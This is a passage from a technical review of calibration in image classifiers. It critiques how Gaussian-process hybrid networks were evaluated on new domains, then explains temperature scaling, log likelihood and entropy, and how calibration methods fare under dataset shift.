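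Bradshaw and colleagues describe a log likelihood of -2.3 as the ideal "I don't know", and they are encouraged that the hybrids came closer to it. But three of the hybrids' four scores on the harder sets are below -2.3, so a uniform prediction would have scored better in those cases. On SVHN, predicting the uneven class frequencies for every image would score -2.223. The small hybrid beat this baseline by only 0.07 nats, and the deeper hybrid fell below it. The deeper hybrid's accuracy was 23.2%, not far above the 19.6% a classifier would get by always answering "1".

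The team published one score per model on each set, with no error bars. Small differences may therefore be due to chance, especially on ANOMNIST, which has only 900 images.

### What the output rule contributes

The hybrids differ from the plain networks in their output rule as well as in their Gaussian processes. They use the robustmax, which gives a fixed probability of 1 - β to the class with the highest score and divides β equally among the others. Since the scores are uncertain, the model averages this rule over their possible values. If P_k is the probability that class k has the highest score, the final probability with ten classes is

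p_k = (1 - β) P_k + β (1 - P_k)/9.

The team set β to 0.001, the value used in *MCMC for Variationally Sparse Gaussian Processes* (2015). This puts a floor of about -9.1 on a hybrid's log likelihood for each image, whereas a softmax has no floor. On Semeion, the small plain network averages -9.609, lower than the worst score a hybrid could get on a single image.

The published numbers are enough to show that the floor matters. Suppose the small plain network's probabilities had gone through the same formula, with its own p_k in place of P_k. Its top-ranked class always has a probability of at least 0.1, so each correct prediction would score at least -2.303, and each error would score at least -9.105. With an accuracy of 24.9%, the average could not have been lower than

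0.249 × (-2.303) + 0.751 × (-9.105) = -7.411.

The floor alone would thus have raised the plain network's score by at least 2.2 nats, about a third of the 6.8-nat gap between the two small models. Finding the exact share would require the scores of the individual images.

The floor is only part of the explanation. A hybrid that was right on 32.0% of the Semeion digits and as confident as the rule allows on every one would score about -6.19. The small hybrid scored -2.841, so it must have given the correct class far more than the minimum probability on many of its errors. Its correct predictions each scored between -2.303 and 0, so its errors averaged between -3.09 and -4.18. On a typical error, it gave the correct class a probability between 1.5% and 4.5%. For the small plain network, the same calculation gives 3 to 6 in a million.

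In their appendix, Bradshaw and colleagues show how much depends on β. They trained a plain network and two hybrids on CIFAR-10 and tested them on its ordinary test set.

| Model | Error rate | Log likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 23.1% | -1.235 |
| Hybrid, β fixed at 0.001 | 22.3% | -1.612 |
| Hybrid, β learned in training | 22.5% | -1.090 |

The learned β was about 0.04, which raises the floor to -5.4. With this β, the hybrid went from scoring worse than the plain network to scoring better, while its error rate barely changed. The team attributes the first hybrid's poor score to confident errors, so the Gaussian processes had not prevented overconfidence even on the original domain.

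The robustmax may also have held the hybrids back. *Multi-Class Gaussian Process Classification Made Conjugate* (Galy-Fajou, Wenzel and colleagues, 2019) compared it with other output rules for Gaussian processes that work directly on the data, without a neural network. When three artificial classes overlapped, the robustmax gave probabilities near 0 or 1 and was badly calibrated. On five real datasets, it had a worse log likelihood than the paper's own softmax-like rule, except on MNIST, where the classes are easy to separate. The digit classes in SVHN's blurred photographs of house numbers probably overlap much more than those in MNIST, so a more gradual rule might have helped the hybrids on SVHN.

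The transfer test includes only the hybrid with an RBF kernel, so it cannot separate the effect of the kernel from that of the output rule. A hybrid with a linear kernel would have been a useful control, because it has the same floor but does not become uncertain with distance in the way the RBF kernel does. The team did train one on MNIST, where the two hybrids had similar error rates and the RBF version had the better log likelihood. That result supports the team's explanation that the kernel limits overconfidence. The team also did not recalibrate the plain networks before the comparison, which can change which model has the higher log likelihood.

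### The missing entropies

In their introduction, Bradshaw and colleagues report that the hybrids gave more uncertain outputs on new domains, but their transfer results do not include entropies. They plot entropy only for images they altered to fool a classifier, by changing every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. As the alterations to the MNIST digits grew, the small hybrid's entropy rose towards that of a uniform prediction. This is encouraging, but such alterations are very different from a change of handwriting.

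Log likelihood can't replace entropy here. The earlier Model A gave its top class a probability of 0.9 on every image and still scored exactly -2.303, because it was right half the time. The small hybrid was only 27.6% accurate on SVHN, so with a score of -2.151 it could not have been that confident on every image. On a typical error, it gave the correct class a probability between 5% and 12%. But this does not show how the rest of the probability was divided, or whether entropy was higher on the errors than on the correct predictions. NLL minus mean entropy would have shown whether the hybrids were still overconfident, and reporting it would have added one column to the table.

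Tran, Bonilla and colleagues later did part of the missing check in *Calibrating Deep Convolutional Gaussian Processes* (2018). They trained the same type of hybrid on MNIST and showed it images of the letters A to J. Its predictions for the letters were mostly uncertain, but a version with more convolutional layers gave low-entropy predictions for a large fraction of them. This agrees with the transfer test, where the deeper hybrid had a lower log likelihood than the small one on both Semeion and SVHN.

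### Can learned features undo the caution?

A Gaussian process becomes uncertain when an image's features are far from those of the training images. In a hybrid, the network produces the features, and training can change them. If the network gives an unfamiliar image features close to those of the training 3s, the Gaussian processes will confidently predict a 3.

Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, argue that the training objective itself encourages bad features. Their argument starts from regression, where the model predicts a number and the objective has an exact formula. For N training points with targets y, the log probability of the targets is, apart from a constant,

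-½ ln|K + σ_n² I| - ½ yᵀ (K + σ_n² I)⁻¹ y,

where K holds the kernel's values for all pairs of points, I is the identity matrix and σ_n² is the noise variance. The first term is a complexity penalty, and the second measures how well the model fits the data. The argument then runs as follows.

1. Write the matrix K + σ_n² I as σ_f² M, where M no longer contains the overall scale σ_f².
2. Find the σ_f² that maximises the objective. It is yᵀ M⁻¹ y / N.
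3. With this value, the data-fit term is always -N/2, whatever features the network has learned.
4. Any further improvement must therefore come from the complexity penalty, which equals (N/2) ln σ_f² + ½ ln|M|. Ober and colleagues argue that σ_f² has little room to shrink without harming the fit, so training mainly reduces ln|M|.
5. The determinant |M| shrinks when the points are highly correlated. A flexible network can achieve this by moving all the features together, including those of points that have nothing to do with each other.

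In an example with 200 data points, the data-fit term settled near -100, as step 3 predicts. The hybrid's fit was jagged and very inaccurate outside the training data, and under the learned kernel almost all points were nearly identical. A plain network with the same layers overfitted less.

The argument does not carry over exactly to classification, so Ober and colleagues also ran a test on 5,000 MNIST images in a single batch. They started all models from the same trained network. The plain network reached almost zero loss without harming its test accuracy, while the hybrid that kept training its network overfitted significantly. A hybrid with a frozen network had the best test accuracy by a small margin.

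Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* that the same pressure leads the network to map images unlike the training data onto the features of training images. They repeated the two-crescents test and found that a hybrid with an ordinary network was certain far from the data, the opposite of what the 2017 illustration was meant to show. They also suggest that reducing the features to a small number raises the risk. The deeper 2017 hybrid had 50 features and the small one had 100, which might help explain why the deeper hybrid did worse, but the two differ in many other ways.

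Four of the researchers who introduced deep kernel learning have since replied. Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, object to step 4 because the best σ_f² depends on the targets and on M, so the complexity penalty still contains a measure of fit. They add that the original argument would apply to almost any kernel. A standard Gaussian process could also shrink the determinant with an enormous lengthscale, which would make its fits look almost like straight lines, but this does not happen in practice.

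Two noise-free data points illustrate the reply. If their correlation is ρ, then |M| = 1 - ρ². Raising ρ from 0 to 0.9 lowers ½ ln|M| by 0.83 whatever the targets are, which is the effect Ober and colleagues describe. But the full penalty also includes ln σ_f², which depends on the targets. The full penalty falls by 1.47 if the targets are 1 and 1, and rises by 1.47 if they are 1 and -1. The objective therefore favors correlation between points with similar targets and penalizes it between points with opposite ones.

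The reply corrects a step in the derivation that van Amersfoort and colleagues also rely on, but it does not remove the overfitting in the experiments. Wilson and colleagues accept that the objective can be misaligned with performance on new data, and they recommend choosing a training procedure that suits the problem, such as training the network first and then freezing it. *Deep Kernel Learning for Stratifying Glaucoma Trajectories* (2026) still lists overfitting as a risk, with small batches and extra regularisation as remedies.

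 The glaucoma paper attributes the risk to the large number of adjustable parameters that the network adds to the kernel.

Even with the correction, the objective does not protect the classifier on a new domain. It rewards correlation between images of the same digit, which is what a classifier needs on MNIST, but it does not specify where the network should place a house number or a digit that touches the border.

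Ober and colleagues also provide evidence in the hybrids' favour. It does not depend on a floor, because their hybrids used a softmax instead of the robustmax. They trained networks and hybrids on CIFAR-10 and tested them on its test set. The table gives the log likelihoods, and the three models in each row trained on the same images. Augmentation means adding randomly cropped and mirrored copies of the training images.

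| Training | Plain network | Hybrid, network frozen | Hybrid, all parts trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation, batches of 100 | -2.30 | -1.14 | -1.13 |
| No augmentation, batches of 500 | -2.88 | -1.07 | -1.45 |
| Augmentation, batches of 100 | -0.90 | -0.68 | -0.64 |
| Augmentation, batches of 500 | -1.38 | -0.67 | -0.84 |

Accuracy was nearly the same within each row, so the hybrids' advantage comes from their probabilities. In the first row, the plain network averaged -9.48 on the images it got wrong, and the fully trained hybrid averaged -5.24. The advantage is much smaller with augmentation, where a plain network that had stopped training earlier scored -0.70 and the best hybrid scored -0.64.

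Training all parts of the hybrid worked about as well as freezing the network, or slightly better, with batches of 100, but clearly worse with batches of 500. Ober and colleagues conclude that the randomness of small batches protects these hybrids from overfitting. The 2017 digit hybrids trained all their parts on batches of 250 and 128, between those two sizes, so it is unclear how much this harmed their features. Bradshaw and colleagues could have checked by including a hybrid with a frozen network in the transfer test.

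## Tuning each model's temperature before comparing log likelihoods

Bradshaw and colleagues compared plain networks with hybrids without first correcting the scale of either model's scores. If a network's logits are all too large by the same factor, its log likelihood will be worse even when it ranks the classes well. Temperature scaling corrects the scale with one fitted number per model, and every model needs this step before their log likelihoods can be compared fairly.

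### How temperature scaling works

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a positive number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / (exp(z_1 / T) + exp(z_2 / T) + … + exp(z_K / T))

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, a higher one spreads them out, and a lower one concentrates them on the top class. The cat picture from the first section, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, gives these results.

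| Temperature | Cat | Dog | Horse | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.441 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.832 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 | 1.020 |

A tester who saved only the probabilities can raise each one to the power 1/T and rescale them to sum to 1. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that this gives the same result as dividing the logits by T, so the method also works for models without logits, such as the digit hybrids.

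They also prove that a classifier's entropy on an image never falls as T rises. The tempered distribution is the closest to the original in Kullback-Leibler divergence of all distributions with the same entropy. A change of temperature alone can move a model's mean entropy almost anywhere between 0 and ln K, so raw entropies are as hard to compare between models as raw log likelihoods.

Dividing all of a single network's logits by the same positive number keeps them in the same order, so its top-ranked class and accuracy don't change. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other linear adjustment of the logits has this property in general. Matrix scaling is more flexible. It multiplies the logits by a fitted matrix and adds a constant for each class, but it can change the predicted class, and with 1,000 classes it has 1,001,000 numbers to fit.

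Giving each member of an ensemble its own temperature can change the ensemble's accuracy. Suppose one member gives classes A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The average probability is higher for A, at 0.55. If the first member is given a temperature of 2, its probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25, and the average is then higher for B, at 0.525.

### Fitting the temperature

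The tester runs the frozen classifier on labelled images that it did not train on and picks the T with the lowest NLL. Training images are unsuitable because a large network may classify nearly all of them correctly and so look underconfident on them. ECE is a poor criterion for choosing T because a very high temperature makes every prediction nearly uniform, which brings ECE close to zero when the classes are equally common.

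The best temperature is easy to find because the NLL is a convex function of 1/T, with exactly one minimum if the classifier makes at least one error on the fitting images. With no errors, the NLL keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the fit makes the classifier as confident as possible. This can easily happen with a small fitting set, since a classifier that is 99% accurate makes about 50 errors on 5,000 images but only about two on 200. Mattei and Loureiro suggest either adding a little regularisation or requiring T to be at least 1, so that tuning can never add confidence.

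The fitted temperature can also help identify broken models. *STAMP* (2026), which compares ImageNet models, fits each model's temperature on 2,000 held-out validation images because the scale of the logits varies with the architecture. The working models all had temperatures of 1.37 or less. A few models had temperatures of 5.76 or more, and these turned out to have broken output layers, with accuracies of 0.2% at most. When a model's outputs contain no information about the correct labels, uniform predictions give the best log likelihood, so fitting raises the temperature.

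### Why NLL equals mean entropy after the fit

At the fitted temperature, a classifier's mean NLL on the fitting images equals its mean output entropy on those images. To derive this, let b = 1/T and let Z be the softmax denominator.

1. The NLL of an image is ln Z - b z_y, where z_y is the logit of the correct class.
2. Its entropy is ln Z - b m, where m is the average of its logits, weighted by the tempered probabilities.
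3. NLL minus entropy is therefore b (m - z_y).
4. The derivative of ln Z with respect to b is m, so the slope of the NLL with respect to b is m - z_y.
5. At the minimum, the mean slope over the fitting images is zero, and so is the mean of NLL minus entropy.

NLL minus mean entropy measures overconfidence, and fitting the temperature makes this gap zero on the fitting images. The gap should also be near zero on other images from the original domain, apart from sampling noise. A clear gap on the new domain means that the temperature no longer fits there. Because NLL is convex in inverse temperature, the sign of the gap shows the direction of the error. A positive gap means that a higher temperature would have scored better.

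In the example from the section on log likelihood, model A was right half the time at a confidence of 0.9, and model B was right 40% of the time at a confidence of 0.5.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw log likelihood | -2.303 | -2.011 |
| Fitted temperature | 2.00 | 1.23 |
| Tuned log likelihood | -1.792 | -1.991 |
| Mean entropy after tuning | 1.792 | 1.991 |

Tuning reverses the order of the two models. Suppose that A's accuracy falls to 30% on a new domain while its tuned confidence stays at 0.5. Its entropy is still 1.792, but its NLL is 2.231, which is 0.439 higher. The best temperature on the new domain would be 3.26, which would lower the NLL to 2.149. Changing the temperature can't remove the remaining loss, which comes from the lower accuracy.

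### How untuned scores mislead

Ashukha and colleagues argue that comparing log likelihoods at untuned temperatures can rank methods arbitrarily. The scale of a network's logits is a by-product of training and may be far from the best scale for the test images. They recommend comparing models only on the log likelihood at the best temperature, which they call the calibrated log likelihood.

Their clearest case is test-time augmentation for deep ensembles, where each member receives its own randomly cropped and mirrored copy of the image instead of the same central crop. With ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, this improved accuracy but lowered the raw log likelihood, so a tester using raw scores would conclude that it made the probabilities worse. After temperature tuning, augmentation improved the log likelihood for all but small ensembles.

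| Networks in the ensemble | Tuned NLL, central crop | Tuned NLL, random crops |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.823 | 0.855 |
| 10 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| 50 | 0.788 | 0.739 |

With 50 networks, the error rate also fell from 20.6% to 19.4%. Ashukha and colleagues traced the poor raw scores to the extreme crops commonly used for ImageNet. Milder crops did not harm the ensemble's calibration, but extreme crops followed by temperature tuning can give a better final score.

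Tuning the temperature also shrank the advantage of several Bayesian methods. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a single ordinary network matched most of them once each model used its best temperature, except with one older architecture. Part of their apparent advantage in uncertainty had come from better-scaled logits.

*Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) reports similar results for training losses designed to improve calibration. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the ECE was 4.16% with the ordinary loss and between 0.60% and 1.42% with five alternatives. After temperature scaling, it was 1.14% with the ordinary loss and between 0.68% and 1.49% with the others.

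Tuning removes variation in log likelihood that is unrelated to accuracy, which is why log likelihood correlated even more strongly with accuracy after tuning.

Ashukha and colleagues split the test set at random into two halves, fitted the temperature T on each half, and scored the model on the other half. They averaged the results over five random splits. This avoided holding back training images for a separate validation set, which would have made their models hard to compare with published ones trained on the full set. Reusing the test set this way is reasonable when all the images come from the original domain.

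### AUROC for errors and for unrelated images

Tuning the temperature does not make every measure comparable across models. Ashukha and colleagues point out that models cannot be ranked by the AUROC for detecting their own errors, because each model makes different errors and so the detection problem differs for each one.

Suppose a model misclassifies 100 of 1,000 images. Fifty of these errors have higher entropy than every correct prediction, and the other 50 have the same distribution of entropies as the correct predictions, so the AUROC for detecting errors by entropy is 0.75. A second model is identical except that it classifies the 50 high-entropy images correctly, with entropies typical of correct predictions. Its AUROC is only 0.50, although it makes half as many errors and has no more errors that entropy fails to detect.

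A better way to compare the models is to reject the same number of images for each, starting with the most uncertain, and measure accuracy on the rest. With 50 images rejected per model, the first model classifies 94.7% of the rest correctly and the second about 95%. A fixed confidence threshold would be less fair, because the number of rejected images would depend on each model's temperature.

The AUROC for detecting unrelated images can be compared across models because every model has to separate the same two sets. It can still depend on the temperature when the detector uses entropy as its score, because changing the temperature can change the order of the images. For example, an image with two classes tied and all others far behind has an entropy of about 0.69 at temperatures of both 1 and 2, while the entropy of one of model A's predictions rises from 0.545 to 1.792. The tester should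 state which temperature the detector used.

### What carries over to a new domain

Ashukha and colleagues studied only the original domain. Their main argument still applies after a shift, because a badly scaled model is at a disadvantage on any images. Leaving some models untuned therefore confuses scale with knowledge of the classes. The close link between log likelihood and accuracy is less likely to hold after a shift. On Semeion, the deeper plain network was 13 points more accurate than the small hybrid, but its log likelihood was two nats lower, though neither had been tuned.

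The half-split procedure should not be applied to the new domain for the main result, because in real use nobody has labels from that domain when setting the temperature. Fitting the temperature there also hides the failure the test is meant to detect, since it corrects any general overconfidence before the classifier is scored. NLL will match mean entropy on the fitting half no matter how overconfident the classifier was.

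Tuning the temperature also limits how bad a score can look. A very high temperature gives a uniform prediction, so the best temperature never scores below the uniform level on the fitting images. Tuning on Semeion would have raised the small plain network's log likelihood there from -9.609 to at least -2.303. This would have hidden the fact that the network typically gave the correct class a few millionths of the probability when it was wrong.

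In *Multi-View Knowledge Distillation from Crowd Annotations for Out-of-Domain Generalization*, Wright and Augenstein (2022) tested text models on new domains, for example by training on tweets and testing on newspaper articles. They fitted each model's temperature on half of the new domain's test set and scored the model on the other half, over five splits. Their results show which training labels worked best when models could be recalibrated on the new domain, but not how well calibrated each model was before that.

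Fitting a temperature on the new domain is a useful diagnostic. The difference between the score at that temperature and the score at the original one is the loss that changing the temperature alone could remove. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) makes this comparison on Office-Home, a collection of everyday objects in several image styles. Every standard method chose a lower temperature than the one fitted with the new domain's labels. The paper attributes this to accuracy on the original domain overestimating accuracy on the new one, which makes the chosen temperature too small. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports digit experiments in which classifiers calibrated on the original domain had an ECE of 1.54% there and 16.2% on the new one.

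### A procedure for transfer tests

1. Set aside labelled validation images from the original domain. Keep them separate from the training images, from the test set and, if there are enough, from the images used to choose between saved versions.
2. Fit one temperature per model on these images by minimising NLL. Use the same images for every model.
3. Check that NLL and mean entropy agree on the fitting images. If they differ, the search has not reached the minimum.
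4. Apply the same temperature, unchanged, to the original test set and to every new domain.
5. Report raw and tuned log likelihoods, along with the accuracy, the temperature, and NLL minus mean entropy on each domain.
6. If the new domain's labels are used to fit a second temperature, do so by half-splits and put the result in a separate column, marked as a diagnostic that would not be available in practice. Leave it out of the ranking.

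Reporting both scores matters because tuning can make a model worse on the new domain. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained two networks on chest X-rays from one hospital system and tested them on X-rays from another. They used 202 validation images to fit a temperature for each network and condition, where the two conditions were collapsed lung and fluid around the lung. All four temperatures were below 1, so tuning made the models more confident.

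| Network and condition | Temperature | Confidence on errors, raw and tuned | Brier score, raw and tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, collapsed lung | 0.805 | 0.833, 0.864 | 0.049, 0.050 |
| ResNet-50, fluid | 0.746 | 0.721, 0.764 | 0.182, 0.187 |
| DenseNet-121, collapsed lung | 0.820 | 0.791, 0.819 | 0.057, 0.057 |
| DenseNet-121, fluid | 0.764 | 0.702, 0.741 | 0.159, 0.162 |

Zhang and colleagues stress that confidence on errors rose in all four cases, but this was inevitable because with two possible answers, a temperature below 1 raises the confidence of every prediction, right or wrong. The Brier scores, which are better evidence, got slightly worse in three cases and stayed the same in the fourth, though the intervals overlap. The same 202 images had also been used to choose which saved version of each network to keep, which may have made the networks look too good on those images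 and lowered the temperatures. Requiring T to be at least 1 would have left all four models unchanged.

### What else must match

The robustmax in the digit hybrids sets a floor, or minimum probability, for every class, which a softmax does not. Tempering changes that floor, raising it from about 0.00011 to about 0.0035 at a temperature of 2. If the comparison uses a common floor for all models, the tester should therefore apply it after the temperature and fit the temperature with the floor in place.

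Some developers train with softened labels, a technique called label smoothing. With ten classes and the common strength of 0.05, the target is 0.955 for the correct class and 0.005 for each of the others. A network that matches these targets has a logit gap of 5.25, whereas with ordinary labels the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. A difference in raw scores between a smoothed network and an ordinary one therefore largely reflects their different training targets. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, networks trained with both label smoothing and a reward for high entropy had the best raw calibration on most shifted datasets. After recalibration, no training loss consistently beat the ordinary one.

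One recent calibration method sets a separate temperature for each image and also uses a small set of images unrelated to the task. To make the comparison fair, the calibration study gave the same unrelated images, which were photographs of textures, to the other calibrators too. Plain temperature scaling then did at least as well as the newer method, so the benefit had come from the extra images.

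To fit a temperature this way, the tester adds unrelated images amounting to about 10% of the validation set and gives each one a uniform label, 1/K for every class. NLL then equals mean entropy only over the combined set. On the unrelated images, NLL against the uniform labels is at least ln K and mean entropy is at most ln K, so NLL is at least as high as mean entropy. On the original images, NLL must therefore be no higher than mean entropy, so the classifier is usually underconfident on them. This fits the finding that calibrators using outside images sometimes had much higher calibration error on the original domain.

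A tester can tune each member of an ensemble and then average the probabilities, or average first and fit one temperature to the result. If each member is tuned first, its NLL equals its entropy on the fitting images. The ensemble's NLL is then at most the average of the members' NLLs, and its entropy is at least the average of their entropies, so the ensemble is underconfident on those images or, at best, neutral. The calibration study found that tuning before averaging gave better calibration on shifted data, while tuning afterwards often gave better calibration on the original domain. *Post-Hoc Reversal* (2024) describes a third recipe, averaging the tempered logits. Two ensembles are comparable only if they use the same recipe.

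Fitting a temperature to one label per image treats that label as certain. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, instead fitted it to the spread of about 51 human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. For three ResNets, the resulting temperatures were 1.26 to 1.32 times those fitted to ordinary labels, but the Brier score improved by only 0.002 to 0.003. Part of the difference in temperature may be because the ordinary fit minimised NLL, while the human-label fit minimised the Brier score. The choice of labels matters little for clear photographs, but it could matter more for medical images on which experts often disagree. For those images, all the models in a comparison need temperatures fitted to the same kind of label.

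## How the measures change as images move further from the training data

As images move away from the training data, a classifier's accuracy usually falls faster than its confidence. Log likelihood then drops because the classifier makes more errors and assigns them too much probability. A temperature fitted on the original domain corrects some of this overconfidence when the shift is mild, but studies from 2019 to 2026 have mostly found that it helps less as the shift grows.

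### Seven methods on digits and photographs

Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison of uncertainty estimates under dataset shift. They tested seven ways of getting probabilities from a network:

- an ordinary network
- the same network with a tuned temperature
- an ensemble of ten networks
- dropout, which switches off random units during prediction and averages many passes
- a Bayesian network, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight and averages predictions over values drawn from those ranges
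- two cheaper versions of dropout and the Bayesian network, which apply the randomness to the last layer only

The methods had nearly the same accuracy on the rotated and shifted MNIST digits, but the Bayesian network had by far the best Brier score under strong distortion. Its confidence fell further than the other methods' did, and its remaining confident predictions were more often right. It was also the most uncertain on pictures of letters, while most methods stayed confident. Tuning the temperature barely helped. On the distorted digits, nearly every method except the untuned network had a better Brier score than the tuned network.

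For photographs, the team trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet. The table shows the median NLL over the 80 corrupted versions of each test set (16 types of corruption, each at five strengths).

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1.120 | 2.912 |
| Ordinary network, tuned temperature | 0.871 | 2.837 |
| Dropout | 0.771 | 3.046 |
| Dropout, last layer only | 1.086 | 2.858 |
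| Bayesian network | 0.823 | not tested |
| Bayesian last layer | 1.158 | 3.504 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.653 | 2.446 |

(In the published CIFAR-10 results, the labels of the upper and lower NLL quartiles appear to be swapped. The medians are unaffected.)

Tuning the ordinary network's temperature raised its median log likelihood by 0.25 nats on CIFAR-10 but only 0.08 on ImageNet, while the ensemble's median was 0.47 nats above the untuned network's on both. On ImageNet, the medians correspond to a typical probability for the correct class of 5.4% for the ordinary network, 5.9% after tuning and 8.7% for the ensemble. Only the ordinary network had a tuned temperature, so some of the differences among the other methods may come from the scale of their logits.

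Ovadia and colleagues warn that the ranking of methods on MNIST does not hold on other datasets. The Bayesian network ranked third on CIFAR-10, and they had trouble getting it to work on ImageNet at all. This is a reason for caution about the 2017 hybrids, whose transfer test used only digits.

The ECE results show how much tuning helps as the size of the shift changes. The lower quartile over the 80 versions mostly reflects mild damage, and the upper quartile mostly reflects severe damage.

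| Dataset and method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| CIFAR-10, tuned | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| CIFAR-10, ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| ImageNet, tuned | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| ImageNet, ensemble | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

On ImageNet, tuning removed 46% of the ordinary network's calibration error at the lower quartile, 29% at the median and 21% at the upper quartile. The ensemble removed between 61% and 69% at all three. On CIFAR-10, the share removed by tuning stayed fairly steady up to the median, then fell from 61% to 38% at the upper quartile.

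ECE and NLL sometimes ranked methods differently. On ImageNet, dropout had a median ECE of 0.043, less than half that of the ordinary network, but its NLL and Brier score were worse. Ovadia and colleagues conclude that dropout consistently beat temperature scaling. Their ECE results support this, but on ImageNet temperature scaling had better medians for both proper scores, NLL and Brier score.

An ensemble of ten has ten times as many weights as one network, so the team tested whether size alone could explain its better results. Ordinary networks with twice as many filters were no more accurate or better calibrated under medium and strong shifts. A later section covers whether ensembles are more robust or simply better everywhere.

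Tuning can also make results worse. In a test on advertising clicks, the team replaced some of the category values at random to imitate changes over time. The median NLL was 0.788 for the ordinary network, 0.829 after tuning and 0.552 for the ensemble.

### When calibration survives a shift

A shift in the images does not have to ruin calibration. *Expectation Consistency Loss* proves a condition under which calibration survives covariate shift. Let S be the classifier's stated probabilities. Because S depends only on the image X, the true frequency of class k among images with S = s is an average over those images:

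P(Y = k | S = s) = E[ P(Y = k | X) | S = s ].

The quantity inside the average is the same in both domains, so only the mix of images at each value of s can change the result. Calibration carries over exactly when the average is equal in both domains for every s, even if the images differ greatly.

Suppose a classifier gives a confidence of 0.9 to both sharp and blurred digits, and classifies all the sharp ones and 60% of the blurred ones correctly. If three quarters of the images in the original domain are sharp, its accuracy is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.90, and it looks calibrated. If only a quarter are sharp in the new domain, its accuracy is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.70, and it is overconfident by 0.20. A classifier that gave 1.0 to the sharp digits and 0.6 to the blurred ones would stay calibrated for any mixture of the two.

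Temperature scaling can't separate the sharp and blurred digits if they have the same logits, because it applies the same temperature to both. Fitting the temperature on the original domain would leave the classifier's confidence at 0.9, since it is already calibrated there.

The digit experiments in the same paper show that tuning can achieve little after a large shift. The team trained networks on MNIST and USPS, two sets of handwritten digits, tested them on the house numbers in SVHN, and averaged the results over ten runs.

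| Network | ECE, untuned | ECE, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 61.9% | 61.3% |
| ResNet-20 | 68.2% | 68.1% |
| DenseNet-40 | 80.8% | 77.2% |

If the DenseNet was overconfident at every confidence level, its accuracy was at most 19.2%, slightly below the 19.6% that always answering "1" would give. The paper's own training method lowered LeNet-5's ECE to 21.5%, but this result is not comparable with a frozen classifier's because the method is a form of domain adaptation that trains on unlabelled images from the new domain.

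### Natural shifts and pretrained networks

Most of these results come from artificially damaged images or images of digits. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* covers eight tasks with natural shifts. Four are medical: chest X-rays from another hospital, mammograms from other scanners, tissue samples with different staining, and eye photographs from other countries. The other four are animal photographs from new camera sites, a move from photographs to drawings and other image types, and two sets of everyday photographs whose classes contain different subtypes at test time.

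For each task, the team trained six network designs from scratch and fine-tuned four pretrained models, plus a fifth for the medical tasks. They trained each with each of five losses, for a total of 240 networks trained from scratch and 180 fine-tuned ones. The study reports ECE and the Brier score, so it does not directly show how log likelihood changed.

Fine-tuned networks were substantially better calibrated than those trained from scratch, both on shifted images and on the original domain. This held for every calibration method. The gain was larger in the Brier score, which also reflects the fine-tuned networks' higher accuracy.

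Network size does not explain the difference. Among networks trained from scratch, the larger ones tended to be worse calibrated. A vision transformer trained from scratch also did worse than the same design fine-tuned from DINOv2, a model that Meta pretrained on unlabelled images. Part of the gain on drawings may come from drawings in the pretraining data, but that explanation is less convincing for mammograms.

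Pretrained networks that had been fine-tuned still improved significantly when the team fitted their temperature with a few outside images, the texture photographs described in the previous section. For single networks, this gave the best calibration under shift on all eight tasks.

On five of the eight tasks, the calibrators that did best under shift tended to do worse on the original images, sometimes by a wide margin. The better choice therefore depends on where the images will come from. A hospital that mostly scans its own patients may prefer the ordinary temperature, while a company that sells the same classifier to many hospitals may prefer to calibrate on outside images.

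The calibration study also built ensembles from random combinations of three networks in its pool. With every calibration method, the ensembles were better calibrated under shift than their members, and ensembles of fine-tuned networks were by far the best calibrated. However, using outside images for calibration often made the ensembles' calibration worse on both the original and shifted images. A likely reason is that averaging already lowers confidence, so a second correction in the same direction goes too far. The most reliable method was to fine-tune several pretrained models, tune each one's temperature on ordinary validation images, and then average their probabilities.

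Training length also affects calibration. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, tracked a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 over 200 passes through the data. Its calibration error was lowest after about 60 passes. Further training added little accuracy but made the network more overconfident. It ended up almost as confident on the images it had been uncertain about at pass 60 as on the easy ones.

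To remedy this, they save a copy of the network at that point, start the training again, and penalise the new network when its probabilities move away from the copy's. A second penalty does the same with probabilities derived from the copy's features. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, the ECE fell from 3.36% to 0.54% with almost no change in accuracy. On corrupted images, the ECE was lower than for most rival methods at every corruption strength.

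The gain in detecting unrelated images was much smaller. The AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 images from those of Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, rose only from 0.884 to 0.893, even though the network became about six times better calibrated on familiar images.

### Satellite images under cloud

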